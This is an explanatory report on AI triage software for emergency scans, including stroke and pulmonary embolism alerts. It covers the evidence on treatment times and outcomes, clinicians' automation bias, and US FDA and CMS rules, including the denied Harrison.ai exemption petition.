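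Randomised evidence on reordering alone comes from outside the emergency department. *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway* describes LungIMPACT, a trial in which software moved suspicious chest X-rays up the worklist on some days and not on others. The median time to a follow-up CT was 53 days with or without prioritisation. Time to a lung cancer diagnosis was 44 days with it and 46 without, which is no real difference. Reporting an X-ray some hours sooner does little if the patient then waits weeks for a CT.

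### The Houston trial of stroke alerts

For stroke, the alert goes to the treating team's phones, so the time it saves doesn't depend on the radiologist's queue. In the strongest trial, reported in *Automated Large Vessel Occlusion Detection Software and Thrombectomy Treatment Times* (2023), Martinez-Gutierrez, Kim and colleagues turned on Viz.ai's large vessel occlusion alerts at four Houston hospitals, one at a time. The order was random, except that the large academic hospital went last because its many trainees needed more time to prepare. This stepped-wedge design compares each hospital with itself before the alerts and with the hospitals still waiting for them, so a general improvement in stroke care over the year is less likely to be mistaken for an effect of the software.

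The trial covered 243 patients who arrived at an emergency department and had a thrombectomy. The median time from arrival to the start of the procedure was 100 minutes before the alerts were introduced and 88 minutes afterward. Adjusted for age, sex and stroke severity, the reduction was 11.2 minutes (uncertainty range 4.2 to 18.2). Nearly all of it came between the first CT and the procedure. The time to clot-dissolving drugs, which doctors can usually give after a plain CT, did not change significantly.

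Besides sending alerts, the app let the whole team view the scan on their phones and message one another. The researchers suspect that some staff also moved faster because colleagues could watch the case. The trial can't separate the effects of the alerts, the shared scans and messaging, and being watched. It also excluded patients transferred from smaller hospitals and counted only people who had a thrombectomy, so it can't show whether the software found patients whom doctors would otherwise have missed.

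### Newer evidence from stroke networks

The newer studies are larger and include the small hospitals, but none is randomised. Karlsson, Cadeborn and colleagues (2026), in *Implementation of an AI-supported decision-making tool in a high-volume stroke system*, followed all 970 eligible patients who had a thrombectomy at Gothenburg's university hospital over three years. The region introduced Brainomix at the end of the first year. The adjusted median time from CT to the start of the procedure fell from 47 to 35 minutes.

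Most of the time saved was at the six referring hospitals, where it came to 21 minutes. At the thrombectomy centre, the saving was significant only during working hours, when it was about five minutes. In Gothenburg, the stroke neurologist could use a phone to open images and automatic measurements from any hospital in the region, and the radiologist still reported directly to the neurologist. Gothenburg did not use the software's messaging or its function for flagging thrombectomy candidates. The radiologist's queue did not change, so the time saved there came from sharing images, and perhaps from a second opinion on the scan.

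*CATalyze-AI* aimed to shorten the time before two small Catalan hospitals requested an ambulance to the thrombectomy centre. That time was about the same before the software (59 minutes) and after it (61 minutes), but the time from patients' first arrival to the start of thrombectomy fell by 31 minutes. This seems to be mainly because the share who had a CTA at the small hospital rose from 28% to 81%, so fewer needed another scan at the centre. The researchers had expected the software to reduce the use of CTA, because it can estimate the chance of an LVO from a plain CT.

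The software made little measurable difference in the Mayo Clinic's remote stroke network. The clinic's *Prospective Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Imaging Support Software for Acute Ischemic Stroke* reports that time to thrombectomy went from 156 to 157 minutes, and the share of eligible patients who got either treatment rose from 23.1% to 23.9%. The researchers concluded that they needed larger samples.

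The most dramatic results often come from hospitals that changed several things at once. AuntMinnie's *Viz.ai highlights study results presented at ISC 2026* (2026) describes a Californian hospital where the time LVO patients spent before transfer fell from 202 minutes to 113. The hospital had also introduced standard transfer procedures and a partnership with a larger stroke centre. *The implementation of an artificial intelligence-based software for large vessel occlusion stroke* (Akhter, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) reports faster thrombectomy at one centre after it installed Viz.ai's software, based on a comparison of the two years before July 2020 with the two years after. One of the researchers works for Viz.ai. Stroke hospitals are always trying to shorten these times, so a simple before-and-after comparison can't separate the software's effect from that of other improvements.

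### Thrombectomy rates in England

Software could help more by finding patients who would otherwise get no thrombectomy. Nagaratnam, Neuhaus and colleagues used England's national stroke registry to study 26 hospitals that adopted Brainomix software (*Artificial intelligence imaging decision support for acute stroke treatment in England*, *The Lancet Digital Health*, 2025). The share of stroke patients at these hospitals who had a thrombectomy doubled, from 2.3% in 2019 and early 2020 to 4.6% in 2022 and early 2023.

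Thrombectomy was becoming more common across England at the time, and the rate at the other 81 hospitals rose from 1.6% to 2.6%. If the rate at the 26 hospitals had risen in the same proportion, it would have reached about 3.7%. Their actual rate was about 0.9 percentage points higher than that, or about nine more thrombectomies per 1,000 stroke patients.

Even this estimate could be too high or too low. By the end, 69% of the other hospitals had also adopted AI software, which would shrink the difference between the groups. But the 26 hospitals were not chosen at random, and a hospital that takes part in an evaluation may improve its stroke care in other ways.

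Nagaratnam and colleagues also compared individual patients at the 26 hospitals. Doctors used the software for only 54% of them. Of those, 5.9% had a thrombectomy, compared with 3.4% of the rest. Patients transferred for the procedure spent a median of 128 minutes at the smaller hospital with the software and 192 without.

These comparisons are weaker than the one between hospitals. At some sites a doctor may have had to send the scan to the software by hand, and a doctor who suspects an LVO is more likely to do so. Patients whose scans went through the software had more severe strokes and less disability beforehand, both of which make a thrombectomy more likely. After adjustment for these and other differences, the odds of a thrombectomy were still 57% higher with the software, but a different method of balancing the groups gave 29%.

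The odds more than doubled at the smaller hospitals and rose by 28% at the thrombectomy centres. This fits with the Gothenburg results and with small hospitals having the fewest specialists to read a CTA. Four of the researchers work for Brainomix and hold share options in it, although an outside body and independent clinicians did the analysis.

### Disability and deaths

Faster treatment should reduce disability, but most studies can't detect the difference. The table shows how many patients had little or no disability afterwards, or the closest available measure from each study.

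| Study | Patients | Without software | With software | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Martinez-Gutierrez and colleagues, at 90 days | 243 | 32% | 42% | Not significant |
| Karlsson and colleagues, at 90 days | 970 | 46% across all periods | 46% across all periods | Not significant |
| *CATalyze-AI*, median disability score (0 to 6) at 90 days | 265 | 2 | 2 | None |
| Nagaratnam and colleagues, at discharge | 28,670 | 45.6% | 47.1% | Significant |

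Houston's ten-point difference is uncertain, because after adjustment the result was compatible with anything from less than half to four times the odds of a good outcome. The expected gain from saving 11 minutes is far smaller. At the 8% an hour that Qiao and colleagues found, saving that time would improve the odds of a better outcome by about 1.5%. The steepest estimate, a factor of 0.92 for every 15 minutes of delay, gives about 6%. A trial would need roughly 19,000 patients in each group to detect even a 6% change reliably. A null result on disability in 243 or 970 patients is therefore very weak evidence that the saved minutes don't matter.

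For the same reason, the fall in deaths in Houston, from 31% to 13%, is too large to be explained by treatment starting 11 minutes sooner. Martinez-Gutierrez and colleagues offer no clear explanation. They note that fewer patients in the later group had a clot in the internal carotid artery, which carries a higher risk of death, and that fewer had a serious bleed after the procedure, though either difference could be due to chance. In the English study, 10.5% of patients died in hospital whether or not doctors had used the software.

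The English improvement in disability is small but unlikely to be due to chance, and the patients who had the software were less disabled to begin with. The researchers adjusted for this and still found 16% higher odds of a good outcome, but they advise caution in interpreting the result. They measured disability at discharge because only 22.6% of patients had a six-month follow-up score.

The meta-analysis *Automated Emergent Large Vessel Occlusion Detection Using Viz.ai Software* found shorter treatment times but no significant difference in deaths or length of stay. Patients were 31% more likely to be independent at 90 days when the software was used, but the uncertainty range ran from 3% less likely to 75% more likely. *A Decade of Artificial Intelligence in Stroke Care (2015–2025)* concludes that triage AI "has not yet demonstrably saved function".

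A rough calculation from the English figures suggests that finding more patients helps more people than treating patients sooner. In the pooled trials, one patient ended up less disabled for every 2.6 treated, so nine extra thrombectomies per 1,000 strokes would help three or four people. Treating the other 37 patients 11 minutes sooner would help about one more person at most. The estimate assumes that the extra patients benefit as much as those in the trials, and that the software caused the entire 0.9-point difference.

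A randomised trial could test both assumptions, but it would no longer be easy to run in England. NHS England's *Life changing AI support helping stroke patients get a second chance* (2025) reports that every stroke centre in the country got AI software in the summer of 2024, so researchers would have to remove it from some hospitals to create a comparison group.

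## How clinicians act on alerts, correct and incorrect

An alert saves time only if somebody acts on it, and the first person to see it is often not a radiologist. At the stroke centre Akhter and colleagues studied, emergency doctors, neurologists, radiologists, anaesthetists and the specialists who remove clots shared one app. In Houston, Martinez-Gutierrez and colleagues required the care team to install the app on their phones, and on average, the software finished its analysis less than five minutes after the scan.

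These doctors often have to decide what to do before there is a report. Nobody seems to know how often they look at the full images first. According to Aziz, researchers also know surprisingly little about who uses the software.

### From the alert to a decision

Suppose the software flags a seventy-year-old woman's CTA at 2:20 a.m. The stroke neurologist is at home and can see only a compressed preview of the scan in the app. In a few minutes, the neurologist can open the full CTA on a workstation, or phone the radiologist and ask them to read her scan next. Meanwhile, the neurologist can call in the thrombectomy team, though a few people will lose some sleep unnecessarily if the alert is wrong.

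In a small hospital, the doctor also has to decide whether to transfer the patient. The review *Artificial intelligence in transitional care* includes a study of 262 thrombectomy patients in which transfers from smaller hospitals took 37 minutes less after the hospitals installed Viz.ai's software. The study counted only patients who had the procedure, so it can't show how many others were transferred because of a false alert.

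*New Diagnostic Tools for Pulmonary Embolism Detection* predicts that apps that alert pulmonary embolism response teams will bring time savings similar to those of a stroke programme that cut the time to a procedure from 202 minutes to 55. That looks optimistic, since the Yale study found no significant change in time to treatment.

The larger risk with a pulmonary embolism alert is that an emergency doctor orders a blood thinner straight away. At Aidoc's default setting, slightly more than half of these alerts could be false. A radiologist who reads the scan within the hour can stop the drug after a dose or so. That brief treatment is a small risk for most patients, but not for someone who has just had surgery.

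Doctors may also respond less urgently when no alert comes. Nobody calls the neurologist, the CTA stays in the normal reading queue, and the emergency doctor starts to consider other explanations for the patient's symptoms. This leaves almost no trace in hospital records, because the software sent nothing and nobody wrote down a decision. This mistake worried the US Food and Drug Administration most.

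### The FDA's warning to stroke teams

On 11 April 2022 the FDA sent health care providers a letter about LVO software, the FDA's *Intended Use of Imaging Software for Intracranial Large Vessel Occlusion* (2022). It gave them five pieces of advice:

- The software only picks out scans that look suspicious, and doctors should never let it take the place of an imaging physician's reading.
- It cannot rule out an LVO. A patient whose scan it did not flag may still have one.
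- It can improve workflow by moving suspected cases forward, provided that hospitals use it for triage and not for diagnosis.
- It does not remove any scan from the reading queue. An imaging physician still has to interpret the unflagged scans to the usual standard.
- Doctors should know which arteries the developers designed and tested their product for, because it may not cover all of the arteries in the brain. They can check the current labelling or ask the manufacturer.

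The FDA warned that using the software for anything other than its intended purpose could lead to missed or delayed diagnoses, which could cause injury or death. It asked hospitals to report any harm and said it was working with manufacturers to clarify the software's purpose.

The agency wrote the letter because "information from real-world use" suggested that providers might not know what the software was for. It did not describe that information or say how many patients, if any, had been harmed. The letter is therefore weak evidence of how often doctors misuse the alerts.

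On 26 July 2023 the FDA added a link to *Real-World Performance of Large Vessel Occlusion Artificial Intelligence–Based Computer-Aided Triage and Notification*, the study that found lower sensitivity in M2 and other smaller arteries. The FDA did not change its recommendations.

In Diagnostic Imaging's *FDA Issues Advisory on Use of AI and Machine Learning*, Vivek Bansal, a neuroradiologist at the American practice Radiology Partners, says he thinks any over-reliance behind the misuse comes from teams trying to do the right thing under severe time pressure. Stroke neurologists and surgeons know the brain's arteries well, but may not study CT images as closely as the images they take during a procedure. Following a small branch means scrolling up and down through the slices, which is hard on a phone in a bright room.

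This account is plausible, and it suggests that reminders won't be enough, because a neurologist who knows the software can miss an M2 clot still has to find that clot on a five-inch screen.

### Experiments with wrong results

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output against better evidence. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes two forms, seen in aviation and monitoring tasks. People overlook problems that the system did not flag, and they act on its wrong advice. In the emergency department, a doctor might overlook a clot because the software did not flag it, or prescribe a blood thinner because the software flagged a lymph node as a clot.

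Song, Wang and colleagues ran the experiment closest to a night on call, published in April 2026 as *Commercial artificial intelligence–assisted performance and interpretation time of first-on-call radiology residents*. Six radiology residents read 196 emergency CTPAs alone and then, at least eight weeks later, with software from United Imaging Intelligence, which employs one of the researchers. The average resident missed about 59 of the 243 clots when reading alone and about ten with the software.

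Song and colleagues also counted how often wrong output turned a correct decision into a mistake. This happened for 1.6% of clots and 2.8% of patients without an embolism, which they call low. But the software was seldom wrong, missing only about 15 of the 243 clots. The average resident gave up about four clots (1.6% of 243) that they had found without the software, or roughly a quarter of the clots it missed. Some of these reversals may be ordinary inconsistency between two readings weeks apart.

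The four residents with less than five years' experience changed their minds about 30.6% of clots, and the two senior residents about 7.6%. Most of these changes were improvements, because the juniors had missed so many clots on their own. All six dismissed a lymph node that the software had marked as a clot, but one junior mistook a streak from dense dye in a nearby vein for a clot, as the software had. The residents worked without interruptions on scans free of blurring, so a real night shift would probably be harder.

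Emergency doctors may act on an alert before anyone else. In *Artificial intelligence-assisted reader evaluation in acute CT head interpretation (AI-REACT)*, a British experiment by Novak, Shah and colleagues (2026), 15 emergency clinicians, ten general radiologists and five radiographers read 150 plain head CTs with and without software from Qure.ai, which funded the work and employs three of the researchers. With the software, the 30 readers' overall sensitivity for critical abnormalities rose from 82.8% to 89.7%, and their specificity fell from 84.5% to 78.9%.

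If 100 of 1,000 patients had such an abnormality, these readers would find seven more of them with the software and raise about 50 more false alarms. The readers' overall ability to tell normal from abnormal scans did not improve significantly. Novak and colleagues conclude that the software mainly made readers more likely to call a scan abnormal, and that readers could not reliably dismiss its false marks. The software found only 58% of bleeds within the brain tissue, and readers got no better at finding those.

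The effects are much larger in experiments designed to test wrong results. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) describes a study of 60 mammograms in which the software missed the cancer in 14 and raised a false alarm in another 14. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that when the software missed a cancer, the median reader's sensitivity fell from 71% to 39%. Eye tracking showed that readers looked at these cancers less often and for less time.

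Experience gives scan readers some protection against false results. The table compares two experiments in which readers were shown such results. The aneurysm study, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, used brain artery scans on which the software had marked an aneurysm that was not there. In the mammogram study by Dratsch and colleagues, summarised in *Augmentation or erosion?*, 27 radiologists saw invented suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product.

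| Readers' experience | Mammograms rated correctly, right suggestion | Mammograms rated correctly, wrong suggestion | Brain scans rated normal, no software | Same brain scans rated normal, false mark shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% | 63% | 23% |
| Moderate | 81% | 25% | 60% | 47% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% | 63% | 63% |

The brain scan results come from only nine readers, three at each level. The mammogram figures show the effect of a wrong suggestion more clearly, but that study made the first ten suggestions correct to win the readers' trust, then made 12 of the next 40 wrong. Real emergency software is wrong less often, and readers who seldom see it fail may trust it more. The effect of each mistake could therefore be larger or smaller in practice than in the study.

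Time pressure seems to make the mistakes clinicians make when software misleads them worse, but not more frequent. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the share of tumour cells on microscope images. In 38 of 560 assessments (about 7%), they dropped a correct judgement because the software was wrong, and in 29 they corrected their own mistake. They dropped correct judgements at the same rate with and without a time limit, but performed worse on those assessments under time pressure.

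Clinicians can read an image correctly and still choose the wrong treatment. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, trainees assessed breast images accompanied by misleading risk estimates. They changed the patient's management to fit the estimate in 19.4% of the cases they had classified correctly. The trainees were not treating real patients, but an emergency doctor might likewise order a blood thinner despite doubting that a flagged spot is a clot.

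### Ignored alerts

False alarms can also make staff stop responding to alerts. In the worked example of 1,000 suspected strokes, about a third of the LVO alerts were false. *Artificial intelligence in neurovascular surgery* reports false notifications in up to 20% to 30% of cases in routine use. It warns that clinicians may become desensitised to them, which could delay treatment in a real emergency.

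Radiologists who work with such software complain about it. Del Gaizo, Del Gaizo and Shahoumian (2026), in *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology*, surveyed 65 radiologists who read scans remotely with a program that detects brain haemorrhage. Only 12 thought false alarms were rare enough to be acceptable, and 22 said the extra time spent on them outweighed the benefits. Several said the result sometimes arrived too late to help, and one commented, "Please remove AI completely."

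Each false alarm adds little reading time. In one study included in *Systematic review of commercial artificial intelligence tools*, the median reading took 74 seconds longer when the software had wrongly flagged the scan. At that rate, the 101 false alarms in the Geneva haemorrhage study would have added about two hours over 2,153 scans. Interruptions and self-doubt may matter more. Twenty of the 65 radiologists said that frequent false alarms made them second-guess their decisions.

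In the same survey, 33 radiologists said they trusted the software when it agreed with them, and two said they trusted it when it disagreed. A radiologist who in practice trusted the software only when it agreed would gain almost nothing from it, because it could never change a diagnosis.

In the hospital system that Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues studied, radiologists came to accept most of the software's positive results for pulmonary embolism. Even after five years of use, though, some rejected half of those results and others accepted nearly all. Years of experience did not explain the difference. Radiologists who opened a moderate share of the alert previews, by hovering over them, agreed with the alerts most often, 91% of the time. Those who rarely opened previews and those who often did both agreed 81% of the time. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues suggest that those who rarely opened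 them were bypassing the software and those who often did were checking it closely.

Ignoring correct advice may do more harm overall than following wrong advice. In *Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging*, Gaube, Jussupow and colleagues (2024) had 125 radiologists, other doctors and trainees read 50 head CTs under three conditions: no software, a prediction alone, and a prediction with the suspected bleed marked on the image. Rejecting correct predictions hurt the readers' performance more than accepting wrong ones. Marking the image reduced these rejections, particularly in difficult cases with a haemorrhage. US triage software is not allowed to mark the original image in this way.

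But in practice, software can worsen radiologists' performance. Radiology Business' *AI triage system fails to improve radiologist performance or turnaround times* describes a University of Alabama evaluation of Aidoc's haemorrhage program on nearly 10,000 head CTs. Radiologists were less accurate with the software, and reports on scans with a haemorrhage took longer.

Hospitals can't reduce both missed findings and false alarms by changing the alert threshold. The mammogram researchers recommend thresholds that miss few cancers, because readers look less carefully at scans that the software has passed. The radiologists in the haemorrhage survey asked for fewer false alarms, but at a given level of accuracy, a threshold that produces fewer false alarms also misses more haemorrhages.

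### Whether a human in the loop is a safeguard

Defenders of medical software often point out that a human makes the final decision. Harrison.ai, a radiology software company, made a version of this argument when it petitioned the FDA to exempt several kinds of imaging software, including triage programs, from 510(k) review. According to Carey's *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*, the company argued that radiologists readily notice changes that affect the software's safety, by looking at the images or through routine testing.

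The FDA rejected the petition on 1 April 2026 and specifically disputed this point. It argued that, for an individual patient, nobody may know whether the radiologist or the software is right until after a misdiagnosis. Its example was mammography, where a doctor often needs a biopsy to tell a true alarm from a false one. CTPA has a similar problem, since a positive scan usually leads to treatment without further testing.

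Trained radiologists who read the whole scan catch many of the software's errors, as they did at Northwell for pulmonary embolism. How well this check works depends on the reader's time and skill, the images on the screen, and whether the reader and the software make different mistakes.

Readers are often short of time, and Bansal describes having as many as 40 urgent scans on the list at once. Software can also change where readers spend their time. In Song's experiment, residents took 43 seconds to read a scan without an embolism when they worked alone and 33 seconds with the software, the largest proportional saving recorded. This is efficient if the software is right, but when it misses a small clot, the resident sees the same negative result and may read the scan just as quickly.

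The doctor reading the scan also needs the full set of images. In the system that Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues describe, an alert includes the key slice with a heat map over the suspicious area, and the radiologist can open the complete scan from there. The key slice can help a doctor reject a false alarm, but when the software misses a clot, it selects no slice, and a doctor can find the clot only by going through the whole scan. A doctor who opens only alerts will not find it.

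Treating doctors' skill at reading scans is hard to compare with radiologists', because treating doctors often know more about the patient. A neurologist who has seen that a patient can't lift her right arm knows which side of the brain to search. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) found that radiologists performed better when given information about the patient, but not, on average, when given AI predictions. In Novak's experiment, emergency clinicians with the software reached about the same sensitivity as radiologists without it, 88% for critical abnormalities. That experiment used plain head CTs and excluded patients with previous brain surgery. Following a clot into a small lung artery is a different task, and Song's readers were all radiology trainees, not treating doctors.

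Even a skilled reader adds little if they make the same mistakes as the software. Suppose the software misses 15 of 100 embolisms. A reader who catches 71% of those leaves about four patients undiagnosed. If the reader looks less carefully after seeing the software's negative result and catches only 39%, about nine go undiagnosed. Both rates come from the mammogram study, so the example only illustrates how much automation bias could matter.

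Agarwal and colleagues found that radiologists treated the software's prediction as independent of their own reading, although both came from the same image. If a lymph node resembles a clot, the software and the radiologist can make the same error, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

For brain haemorrhage, the software and radiologists make usefully different mistakes. *Retrospective comparison of three commercial artificial intelligence algorithms* examined 3,902 scans, including 176 with a confirmed bleed. The software caught 24 bleeds that the first radiologist had missed. A second radiologist found 16 of these but missed the other eight. In *Standalone AI Versus AI-Assisted Radiologists in Emergency ICH Detection*, radiologists missed 12 bleeds and the software missed 45, but they never missed the same one. This result probably overstates the difference, because bleeds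 that both miss are the hardest for researchers to count.

A hospital could show the software's result only after the reader has reached an independent conclusion. This would not remove automation bias, since the experts in *Stuck on Suggestions* gave up correct estimates they had already made. It's also hard to combine with triage, because a radiologist who finds a scan at the top of the worklist already knows the software flagged it.

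## Rules and proposals for reading scans without a radiologist

Two bodies of federal law limit how American hospitals can read scans without a radiologist, though neither requires a radiologist to read every emergency CT. Device law, which the FDA enforces, controls what a company may sell and for what purpose. Hospital law controls who may interpret a scan, and leaves most of that decision to the hospital's own doctors.

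### The device class for triage software

US law sorts medical devices into three classes by risk. Any new kind of device starts in class III, the strictest, even if its risk is fairly low. A company can file a De Novo request, which asks the FDA to create a class II category for the product. The FDA then writes "special controls", the requirements that every product in the category must meet.

Viz.ai filed a De Novo request in September 2017 for ContaCT, the LVO program it later renamed Viz LVO. The FDA granted it on 13 February 2018 and added the new category to the federal regulations two years later as 21 CFR 892.2080. The FDA's *Classification of the Radiological Computer Aided Triage and Notification Software* (2020) defines the category as software that notifies chosen clinicians that an urgent scan is ready for review, but does not point to a place in the original image and "does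 not remove cases from a reading queue". The standard of care remains the default for every patient.

Innolitics' *DEN170073*, a copy of the FDA's decision summary, describes the evidence for ContaCT. Viz.ai tested it on 300 CTAs from two US sites, about half of which showed an LVO. Sensitivity was 87.8% and specificity 89.6%. In 44 of the scans that the software correctly flagged, the radiologist's report recorded when the radiologist had called the specialist. That call came an average of 59 minutes after the scan, and the software's notification came after seven. Only 85 of the 300 reports recorded a time at all. The FDA acknowledged that this might bias the comparison but thought a 51-minute difference too large for bias to explain. (The Houston trial later found that alerts brought the start of thrombectomy forward by 11 minutes, so most of a gain in notification time may disappear before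 treatment.)

A program that misses one LVO in eight would be a poor substitute for a radiologist. The FDA accepted it because "trained radiologists read all images per standard of care". If the software misses a clot, the patient still gets the usual care, so the FDA concluded that a miss adds no risk. If it raises a false alarm, a specialist loses a few minutes. Both arguments assume that somebody reads the scan, and the one about missed clots fails completely if nobody does.

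The FDA's order lists five risks, including delays for other patients when flagged scans are read first, and clinicians using the alert as a diagnosis. For all five, it relies on the same two safeguards, testing and labelling. The manufacturer must describe the algorithm and its limits, show that the software triages effectively, and test it on enough patients from important subgroups. The labelling must describe the intended users, suitable scanners and the situations in which the software may fail. Because these controls apply to the manufacturer, the only safeguard in device law against a doctor treating an alert as a diagnosis is a warning that the doctor may not have read.

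### How one clearance leads to the next

Once the FDA has created a class II category, other companies need only a 510(k) and can cite the first product as the predicate, the existing device used for comparison. The FDA does not require companies to repeat the original tests for each new version.

The FDA can clear a software update through a 510(k) without new performance data. According to Innolitics' *K223042*, it cleared Viz.ai's renamed Viz LVO in October 2022, 22 days after receiving an application that contained none. This was reasonable because the algorithm had not changed. The company had revised the indications to state that the software covers only the end of the internal carotid artery and M1, and added information about its limits to the app. The clearance came six months after the FDA's letter to stroke teams about misunderstanding of these limits. But a hospital that saw the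 2022 date might not realise that the accuracy test behind the clearance was more than four years old.

Developers are unlikely to get from triage to autonomous reading through successive 510(k) clearances. To be substantially equivalent to its predicate, a device must have the same intended use, and triage software is intended to bring a scan to a reader sooner. The FDA also specifies that products with the triage code give no information from the image analysis beyond triage and notification. Software that decided a scan needed no radiologist review would fall outside the category, start in class III as ContaCT did, and need its own De Novo request or premarket approval.

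If the FDA granted a De Novo request for software that closes negative CT scans, that product would become a predicate too. Competitors could then submit 510(k)s citing it, so the evidence the FDA accepted from the first company would shape what it asked of the rest.

### What hospital rules require

The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs the main federal health insurance programmes, sets conditions for hospitals that take part in Medicare. FindLaw's *Condition of participation* reproduces the one on radiology, 42 CFR 482.26. A radiologist, who may be part-time or a consultant, must supervise services that use ionising radiation, including CT, but has to interpret only the tests that the hospital's medical staff decide need a radiologist's specialised knowledge.

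The regulation doesn't name the tests that a radiologist must read. In its guidance to hospital inspectors, CMS says that each hospital must have a policy, approved by its medical staff, that identifies them. Inspectors then check that a radiologist reads those tests. A medical staff could therefore let stroke neurologists give the final reading of CTAs without violating this condition, as long as the hospital had granted the neurologists the necessary privileges (permission to do specific kinds of work there).

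A person still has to read the scan. The regulation requires the radiologist or other practitioner to sign reports of their own interpretations, and the guidance specifies that the signer must be the one who "reads and evaluates the findings of the study". Software has no hospital privileges and can't sign, and a doctor who signed its output without opening the images would not have read the study. This is the closest the condition comes to banning autonomous reading, but the qualified person who reads the scan need not be a radiologist.

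| Step | What protects it in the US |
|---|---|
| The scan stays on the worklist after a negative software result | FDA device category, which binds the manufacturer |
| Doctors don't treat the alert as a diagnosis | FDA-required labelling, plus professional judgement |
| A qualified practitioner reads the scan and signs the report | Federal hospital condition |
| That practitioner is a radiologist | The hospital's own policy and custom, unless state law adds a requirement |
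| The reading comes before treatment | Clinical judgement and custom |

Under the guidance, inspectors also ask whether diagnostic radiology is available to the emergency department at all times, and whether the people authorised to interpret scans are ready "within clinically required timeframes". The guidance doesn't specify a number of minutes. Interpreters can work remotely, so a hospital with no radiologist on site at night can use one elsewhere who meets the licensing rules of the patient's state.

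Rural emergency hospitals, which provide emergency and outpatient care but don't admit inpatients, have more freedom. The federal rule, as reprinted by CustomsMobile, allows either a radiologist or "other personnel qualified under State law" to interpret the tests that need specialised knowledge.

CMS wrote the radiology guidance in 2015, before any triage software was on the market. The list of changes in CMS's *Technical Corrections to the State Operations Manual (SOM) Appendix A* (2026) includes no revision of the radiology section.

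### Europe and the UK

European device law has no equivalent of the American rule about reading queues. A manufacturer declares what its product is for, and a notified body, an independent organisation that governments authorise to certify devices, checks the evidence. The EU's Medical Device Regulation puts diagnostic software in a higher risk class the more harm a wrong decision could do. Software that closed stroke scans without a radiologist would probably be in the highest class, because a missed clot can kill or permanently disable a patient. The EU's AI Act will require manufacturers to design such systems so that people can oversee them, but that duty does not yet apply to medical devices.

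The UK has its own device regulations and also accepts European certificates. British radiation law requires hospitals to make sure someone records a clinical evaluation of each diagnostic exposure, and hospital procedures determine who is entitled to do it. Trained radiographers, who are not physicians, already report many X-rays there.

A European company can therefore get a certificate for autonomous reading without persuading a regulator to create a new category. National rules about who reports scans then determine whether a hospital may use the product.

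### The Harrison.ai petition

In the United States, the most prominent recent attempt to loosen the device rules would have changed the review of new products but not the reading of scans. Harrison.ai petitioned the FDA for the change on 22 October 2025, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices*. Under the terms described in the FDA's *Medical Devices; Exemption from Premarket Notification* (2025), a company with one clearance for triage software could have released more triage programs without filing a new 510(k) each time. For detection and diagnosis software, one clearance in any of three related categories would have been enough. In return, the company would have had to monitor its products after release, publish more information about them and train users.

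The petition did not seek autonomous reading. It would have kept every existing special control, and triage software would still have had to leave scans in the queue. The American College of Radiology (2026) notes in its comments to the FDA that the petition would also have limited sales to sites that trained their users, and would have defined a qualified user as someone able to interpret the images without the software. A hospital would still have needed a skilled reader, who might have had to check programs that the FDA had never reviewed.

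Harrison.ai repeated its case after the decision in *Closing the AI Innovation Gap*. The company cites a projected shortage of up to 42,000 US radiologists by 2033 and says AI assists with only about 1% of US diagnostic radiology tasks. Other countries already use software that checks a chest X-ray for more than 100 findings at once, while American companies must put such products through a review designed for narrower ones. Harrison.ai argues that the delay harms patients in rural areas, where an X-ray taken at night may go unread for a long time.

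The radiologist shortage is a serious problem, but the petition was an indirect way to address it. Triage software doesn't reduce the number of scans that radiologists must read, and the detection software in the petition still needs a reader. To ease the shortage, the software would have to make reading faster, which some programs do and others don't.

The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA, 2026) opposed the petition. It argued that AI can miss a finding or put a patient in the wrong place in the queue without anyone noticing, whereas a broken machine would be obvious. It also argued that clearance of one product doesn't show that a company can make another, because a program's success on mammograms is little evidence of how well the next one will work on lung nodules.

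The American College of Radiology took a more conditional position. It reported its members' concerns and listed changes it would want if the FDA granted the petition:

- The earlier clearance should be for the same type of device and for a comparable kind of scan. A clearance for software that reads flat chest X-rays should not exempt software that reads three-dimensional chest CTs.
- A clearance for a narrow program should not exempt one built on a general-purpose foundation model, unless it does a similar narrow task.
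- Companies should publish a summary of each exempted product, to replace the FDA summaries that would no longer exist.
- Companies should take part in an independent national registry that compares the software's performance across hospitals.

Its members also worried that hospitals would have to do the checking that the FDA had stopped doing. A large academic hospital might manage this, but most small practices would have to trust the manufacturer. Small hospitals are also the most likely to have no radiologist on site at night, so the least tested software could end up in hospitals that would struggle to check it.

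### Why the FDA refused

By law, the FDA may exempt a class II device from 510(k) review if the review is not needed to assure safety and effectiveness. It usually considers four factors. The device should have no significant history of misleading claims or inherent risks, and the features that make it safe should be well established. Users should be able to spot harmful changes before they cause injury, or the changes should not materially increase the risk. Finally, changes should be unlikely to move the device into another class. If the FDA doesn't answer a petition within 180 days of receiving it, the petition counts as granted by law. The FDA refused Harrison.ai's petition on 1 April 2026, 161 days after the company submitted it.

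The company addressed the factor about users by arguing that radiologists readily notice the software's errors, but the FDA rejected this argument. The agency also denied that an earlier clearance proves a company's competence. Its evidence, Carey reports, was that over several years it had put every 510(k) under one detection or diagnosis product code on hold, in each case partly because of problems with performance tests or results. Many of the companies that submitted them already had a clearance for similar software.

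Harrison.ai draws the opposite conclusion from the same figure. It thinks that if every application fails at first, including those from experienced companies, the FDA's demands deserve a closer look. Either poor testing or excessive demands could produce the figure, so it can't settle the question alone. But it does weaken the petition's central premise. If experienced companies regularly submit inadequate tests, a past clearance is a weak reason to skip the next review, and if the FDA's standards are the problem, the remedy is to change them.

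The FDA also objected that the petition would have let companies judge their products' risks and decide how closely to monitor them, without giving the agency a way to evaluate those plans. According to Al-Faruque (2026), in *This Week at FDA*, the agency argued that it had no legal power to grant the exemption.

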